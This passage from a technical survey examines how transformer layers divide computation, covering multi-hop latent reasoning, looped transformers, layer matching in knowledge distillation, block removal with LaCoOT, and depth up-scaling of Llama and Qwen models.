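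For two-hop questions, the bridge appeared before the answer, as expected if the model works in stages. For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer appeared before the first bridge. The answer first appeared at the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge appeared at the question's subject at layer 5.6. The researchers suggest that early layers recall many loosely related facts and later attention layers select among them.

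The early answer might come from the wording of the question, since a question about a country's official language suggests "English" before the model has identified the country. The model also may not use an answer that can be read from its state. But the finding still weakens the idea that each hop has its own layer, and it could explain why the depth score stayed flat.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests that transformers have difficulty learning to combine facts within one forward pass (a single run through the layers). It tested whether models could give a birth year that they could find only through another person. Models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens barely learned to do this, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of background text were present.

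Larger commercial models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-hop and 18% of three-hop questions without written reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt as filler raised these scores to 60% and 34%. Filler gives the model more positions but no more layers, so it can't lengthen the longest possible chain of dependent steps, and at least part of the difficulty must come from something other than the limit on that chain's length.

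One explanation, from *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is that a fact stored in an early layer is unavailable to a second hop that takes place later. A model might store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas in layer 10 but not compute "Texas" until layer 20. To answer reliably, it would need a second copy of the fact in a later layer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also locates the problem in the upper layers, which it finds specialise in converting representations rather than in reasoning.

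### Looped transformers

A looped transformer avoids the storage problem by running the same stack of layers several times, so facts in the early layers become available again. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that an ordinary network can imitate such a loop for as many steps as it has layers, and that a loop is the special case in which the weights repeat. Researchers can therefore use looped models to see what extra depth does when it adds no new weights.

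*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) tested two Ouro models, which are looped language models that run their 24 or 48 layers four times and were introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). The prompts listed who had which box and what colour each box contained, then asked, for example, what colour was in Bob's box. The model had to find the box before it could find the colour. On questions that needed only one of these facts, the models scored at least 95% from the first loop. On two-hop questions, which needed both, the smaller model improved from 58% after one loop to 94% after three, and the larger from 65% to 99.5%.

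They then took questions that a model got wrong after one loop and right after three, and inserted the third loop's attention queries, the vectors that tokens use to search earlier tokens, into the first loop. This corrected 90% of the errors in the smaller model and 97% in the larger. Queries from other questions corrected only 24% and 21%, about the same as guessing.

To test what the queries contained, Mu and Wang took them from a scene in which Bob had one box and inserted them into a scene in which he had another. The most common answer, in 45% and 48% of cases, was the colour that Bob's box from the first scene held in the second scene. Only 13% and 8% of answers were the colour it held in the first scene. The queries therefore seem to carry the intermediate result (which box Bob has) more often than the final answer (the colour). In the larger model, however, about a third of the answers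 followed the position of a line in the prompt.

This is good evidence that the computation happens in stages on an artificial task. On natural questions, the correction was weaker in the larger model and absent in the smaller one, and swapping queries did not redirect the search. Mu and Wang also don't know where the model computes the box.

*SanSi* (2026) measured how many dependent steps each loop adds. In one task, each person says that another is lying or telling the truth, and the model has to decide whether the last person is truthful. SanSi, a looped model, reliably followed 3 steps after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four, although its longest training examples had 8 steps. Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model with three times as many parameters, followed 3. The number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of loops, rather than doubling as in the hopping task.

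More loops don't always mean more stages. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four looped models. In three of them, each layer's state soon settled to nearly the same value on every loop, so further loops changed almost nothing, as in the persistence reading.

### Matching steps to a shallower network

No study seems to have traced dependent steps in a deep network and shown that one layer of a shallower network does the same computation. Csordás and colleagues matched layers between two Qwen models but did not trace such steps through the matched layers. Blayney and colleagues came closest, finding that one loop of a looped model often goes through the same phases as a whole ordinary model, first mixing information between tokens and later refining the prediction. But they compared a loop with an entire network, not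 several layers with one, and they examined general patterns of activity rather than particular results.

Two-hop factual questions would suit such a study because it seems possible to answer them either in one layer or in steps. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes how a transformer could answer multi-hop questions without written steps if the width of its feed-forward layer were roughly proportional to the number of entities times the number of relations. Researchers could train a shallow network with one layer of that width and a deeper network with narrower layers on the same facts, then look for a representation of the bridge entity in the deeper one. If altering that representation changed the next layer's update, and deleting the wide layer from the shallow network removed its ability to answer the same questions, they would have an example of depth splitting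 one layer's work into steps. A similarity score might still miss the match, since the shallow network would not need to represent the bridge entity.

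## Turning deep networks into shallow ones and back

If one layer of a shallow network can compute what several layers of a deep network compute, engineers should be able to replace several layers with one, or one with several. They already do both, mostly to reduce the compute needed to run or train models. Conversions that work without retraining are better evidence of how the original layers divided the computation, because a shallow network that is retrained enough may learn a different way to do the task.

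### Training a student on all of a teacher's layers

Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Many versions train the student's layers, as well as its outputs, to resemble the teacher's, so researchers have to decide which layers to pair. For a student with 4 layers and a teacher with 12, they usually choose evenly spaced teacher layers. *ALP-KD* (2020) argues that such choices are somewhat arbitrary and ignore much of what the teacher has learned.

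Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-EMD*, instead used a soft map from optimal transport, the method that Shah and Khosla later used to compare finished networks. The teacher was BERT, a 12-layer language model. The cost of matching student layer i with teacher layer j is

d_ij = MSE(H_i W, T_j),

where H_i and T_j are the two layers' activations, W is a learned linear map, and MSE is the mean squared error. A similar cost compares the layers' attention patterns. For each batch of training examples, the method finds the cheapest map f and then trains the student to reduce the total cost, Σ f_ij d_ij. The student's layers therefore change to fit the map, and the map changes to fit them.

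At first, all the layers of each network have equal weight, as in MOT, so a corner solution gives each layer of a 4-layer student exactly three teacher layers. After each batch, the method adjusts the weights. If c_i is the average cost of matching teacher layer i, its new weight is proportional to

exp((Σ c_j / c_i) / τ),

where the sum runs over all teacher layers and a smaller τ makes the differences between weights larger. The full method averages two such weights, one from activations and one from attention patterns.

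In the example with two shallow layers and three deep ones, D2 is unrelated to either shallow layer, and the matching costs of D1, D2 and D3 are 0.1, 1.0 and 0.1. MOT has to give D2 a third of the mass. After one update, the adjustable weights would give it 15% if τ = 10 and almost nothing if τ = 1 (Li and colleagues tried both values). The rule can therefore nearly exclude a layer that has no counterpart, but it also gives little weight to any teacher layer that is hard for the student to imitate, which might be a layer whose computation the student lacks.

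### Soft maps against fixed pairs

Li and colleagues tested their students on the nine language tasks of the GLUE benchmark. The teacher's average score was 79.58.

| Method | Layer map | 4-layer student | 6-layer student |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-PKD | Fixed pairs | 72.60 | 76.61 |
| TinyBERT | Fixed pairs | 73.51 | 78.77 |
| BERT-EMD | Soft map with adjustable weights | 74.66 | 80.00 |

On four of the tasks, they also tried a soft map with equal weights. It beat TinyBERT by 0.1 to 1.4 points, and adjusting the weights added another 0.2 to 1.5. Comparing each student layer with all the teacher layers, without optimal transport, did worse than either soft map.

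The 6-layer student did slightly better than its teacher, so six layers are enough for these tasks after suitable training. The student could reach the same answers in a different way, so this result doesn't show that each of its layers performs the computation of two teacher layers.

Another method in the comparison, BERT-of-Theseus, gives more direct evidence. It gradually replaces the teacher's layers with substitutes during training, so each substitute has to work with the teacher layers around it. Its 6-layer student scored 78.18. One trained layer can apparently replace about two, but this doesn't establish whether the original two were steps of one computation.

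The soft maps also varied between tasks. The map stayed close to the diagonal for MNLI, a large dataset, while for RTE, a much smaller one, each student layer could learn from any teacher layer. Both tasks involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, so we might expect them to need similar computations.

Li and colleagues averaged each map over a full pass through the training data, which may account for part of the difference. For networks with 4 and 12 layers, a corner solution can use at most 15 of the 48 possible links. If the solver returned corner solutions, a map that used nearly every link must have combined different maps from different batches. A map that changes so much between batches is poor evidence of a fixed correspondence between layers.

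### How much the choice of map matters

Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, tested maps that should fail if layer order is important. One trained the student's early layers to resemble the teacher's late layers and vice versa. Another matched every student layer with the teacher's middle layer. The table shows accuracy on MNLI for students that started with weights copied from a 12-layer teacher:

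| Layer map | 3-layer student | 6-layer student | 9-layer student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer matching | 77.4 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| In order | 79.7 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Reversed | 79.2 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| All to the middle layer | 79.4 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| Random order | 79.0 | 82.3 | 84.4 |

For 3-layer students, the reversed map gave most of the benefit of the ordered one. When these students started from random weights, matching everything to the middle layer scored highest, at 74.0, compared with 72.5 for the ordered map and 63.2 for no layer matching.

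Yu and colleagues explain this by the angle between two lines drawn from a student layer's state to the states of two teacher layers. This angle is usually less than 90 degrees, so training the student towards either teacher layer moves it in roughly the same direction.

They conclude that the choice of map doesn't matter much, but their results for the 6-layer student are less clear, since the ordered map added 1.4 points and the reversed map added nothing. BERT-EMD's advantage over TinyBERT is of similar size, so the choice of map could explain it. But a map that helps training doesn't necessarily show which layers do the same work. The reversed map, for example, helped the 3-layer student.

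Later results are also mixed. *DistillLens* (2026) trains students to match the predictions that the logit lens reads from a teacher's intermediate layers. Every choice of layers beat the baseline, but spaced-out layers worked better than consecutive ones. *CompoDistill* (2025) distils the attention patterns of models that process images and text. Matching groups of layers worked better than matching evenly spaced pairs. It also worked better than pairing each student layer with the most similar teacher layer that kept the layers in order, so the most similar layer is not always the best one to learn from.

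### Training blocks to become removable

Instead of training a separate student, Quétu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *LaCoOT*, train a single network so that some of its blocks can be removed afterwards. They add a penalty to the usual loss:

loss + (λ/K) Σ D_k,

where K is the number of blocks that they consider for removal, D_k is the distance between the inputs and outputs of block k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

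To compute D_k, they project a batch of the block's inputs and outputs onto a line, sort both sets of numbers, pair them in order, and take the root-mean-square difference. They choose the line that makes this difference largest. After training, they replace the block whose D_k is smallest with a direct connection and test the network again. They repeat this, without retraining, until accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount.

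This distance doesn't depend on which input produced which output. A block that turns 1 into −1 and −1 into 1 changes every input, but its distance is zero if the two values are equally common. The supplement to *LaCoOT* (2025) says that a zero distance means the block leaves its input unchanged, which doesn't follow. The network's accuracy after a block is removed is better evidence of whether that block was idle.

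In their 2024 preprint, Quétu, Hezbri and Tartaglione give the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after each removal. Four of the network's eight blocks have inputs and outputs of the same size, which the method requires.

| Blocks removed | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.77% | 91.38% | 90.93% |
| 1 | 91.68% | 91.39% | 90.93% |
| 2 | 79.93% | 91.37% | 90.93% |
| 3 | 77.63% | 91.31% | 90.95% |
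| 4 | 64.46% | 89.01% | 90.99% |

With the stronger penalty, removing all four blocks didn't reduce accuracy and cut the number of arithmetic operations by 54%. The only loss, less than one percentage point, came from the penalty during training. The method preserved accuracy by training the other blocks to do nearly all the computation, so the four blocks were practically inactive before removal. It didn't transfer their work to the other blocks after training.

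A control in the supplement supports this interpretation. A network built with only the four remaining blocks and trained from scratch reached 91.45%, compared with 90.99% for the folded network before retraining and 91.42% after. Extra depth hardly helped on this dataset, since all the shallower versions scored between 90.59% and 91.96%.

The column without a penalty is better evidence of how an ordinary network uses its blocks. Removing all four led to a loss of 27 percentage points, so the rest of the network couldn't fully replace them without training. The intermediate figures are less informative because, in a network trained without the penalty, distance is a poor guide to a block's importance, and removing blocks at random could work better than removing those with the smallest distance. The 27-point loss is consistent both with the blocks dividing one layer's computation into steps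 and with them performing distinct stages.

The penalty worked much less well on Flowers-102, a collection of flower photographs in 102 classes. Without it, removing the four blocks reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 89.3% to 5.9%. With λ = 5, accuracy was only 60.9% before any removal and fell to 18.8% after all four blocks were removed. This may be because the task is harder, or because the network started with weights trained on ImageNet, so its blocks already did useful computation.

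Quétu and colleagues also fine-tuned a 28-block image generator with the penalty for 5,000 steps. They measured image quality by FID, which compares generated images with real ones; lower scores are better. The original generator scored 2.9. Removing two blocks raised the score to 118.6 without the penalty and 56.2 with it. Removing a middle layer or two usually harms language models much less. But an image generator of this type runs its network many times to make one image, so small errors can build up.

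### When two layers really become one

Two layers can be folded exactly if there is no nonlinear operation between them. If the first multiplies its input by W₁ and the second multiplies the result by W₂, one layer can do both:

W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x.

As in the three-bit parity example, a single layer can replace both layers, even though the second depends on the first one's result.

Liao et al. (2026) found in *Layer Collapse Can Be Induced by Unstructured Pruning* that removing a network's smallest weights can make whole layers linear. In networks with more parameters than they need, this caused little or no loss of performance. The *LaCoOT* supplement includes a test of NEPENTHE, a method from this line of work, on the image transformer Swin-T. Accuracy rose from 91.67% to 92.29%, but arithmetic operations fell by only 1.6%. The merged matrices came from the same feed-forward part, so the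 method combined two halves of a layer, not two successive layers. Residual connections prevent this kind of merging between layers because they also carry the first layer's input forward.

Calvo González and colleagues' parallel layers come closer to folding two transformer layers into one, but only where the layers aren't stages.

### Building new layers from their neighbours

Depth up-scaling makes a trained language model deeper by inserting new layers and training it further. In *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling*, Cao, Wang and Aletras (2025) expanded Llama-3.1-8B from 32 to 48 layers this way. They put all 16 new layers in the top half, each between two existing layers.

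Cao and colleagues build a new layer by averaging the weights of its two neighbours. They first use optimal transport to match units with similar weights, then rearrange one layer's weights to fit the other's. Averaging the weights directly would be simpler, but units in the same position in two layers need not correspond, so the averaged unit may not perform either unit's function well.

They then set the output matrices of the new layer's attention and feed-forward parts to zero, so the layer adds nothing to the residual stream and the expanded model initially behaves exactly like the original. Training can still change the layer because its internal units respond to the input. The first training step can adjust the output matrices, and later steps can adjust the other weights.

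Cao and colleagues trained only the new layers, on 1.5 billion tokens of text. The expanded model averaged 68.84 on seven benchmarks, compared with 66.25 for the original model after all its weights were trained on the same text. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 74.47 with new layers and 73.59 without.

The comparison doesn't show how much the new layers improved Llama, because Cao and colleagues don't report benchmark scores for the original model. Llama's perplexity was 7.33 before this training. Afterwards, it was 7.73 on the WikiText test with the new layers and 8.35 without them. If all three figures come from the same test, the training made both models worse at predicting this text, and the expanded one worsened less because its old layers were frozen.

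Other ways of building the new layers did almost as well:

| Starting weights of the new layers | Output matrices not set to zero | Output matrices set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours aligned, then averaged | – | 68.84 |
| Neighbours averaged without alignment | 68.44 | 68.62 |
| Copy of a neighbour | 68.59 | 68.82 |
| Random | 67.11 | 68.43 |

Aligning the units added only 0.02 points over copying a neighbour. Even random layers came within half a point, provided they initially had no effect. If new layers needed to start halfway between their neighbours, random ones should have done much worse. Alignment helped a little more in a smaller Llama model, where the average score was 51.97 with alignment, 51.67 with copies and 51.58 with random layers.

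### What happens before any training

Methods that don't start with idle layers show how well a model tolerates extra steps. SOLAR, one of the methods in Cao and colleagues' comparison, joins two overlapping copies of the model, so that Llama-3.1-8B runs its layers 9 to 24 twice. Before any further training, this raised perplexity from 7.33 to 9.01. If each of those layers were a step that had to happen exactly once, we would expect perplexity to rise much more. In one of the larger models, however, perplexity became infinite.

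*LESA* (2025) comes closer to inserting real intermediate steps, by training a small network to predict a new layer's weights from those of its neighbours. It argues that copying layers ignores what each one specialises in. In Cao and colleagues' tests, inserting the predicted layers raised perplexity to 9.35 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 11.57 to 871.50 in the 1-billion-parameter one. They suspect that the smaller model had too few layers to train the predictor. But even an accurate halfway layer might hurt performance at first, because its neighbours would still make their full updates and the residual stream could overshoot.

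### What inserted layers learn to do

Cao and colleagues measured only how widely the transport plan spread each unit's mass over units in the neighbouring layer. More spreading went with better performance, but they compared only three methods. They didn't remove or alter the new layers after training to find out what those layers did.

Their training procedure also makes it unlikely that a new layer took over part of an old layer's computation. The old layers kept their weights, so they could still do everything they had done before, and training didn't push them to do less. The new layers could improve the model by adding computations or correcting the old layers' outputs, so a better model after this kind of expansion isn't evidence that one layer's computation has been split into steps.

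Training all the layers together could redistribute the work among them. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) studied language models that grew during training, with new layers gradually stacked in the middle. These models made better use of their later layers than models that had their full depth from the start. They also developed blocks of layers whose order could be changed.

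This is some evidence that added layers can learn to do useful work, but we would not expect the blocks in a strict chain of stages to be interchangeable. Their interchangeability doesn't rule out stages, since swapping similar blocks may not reveal dependence between them, and the blocks may have started as copies of one another.
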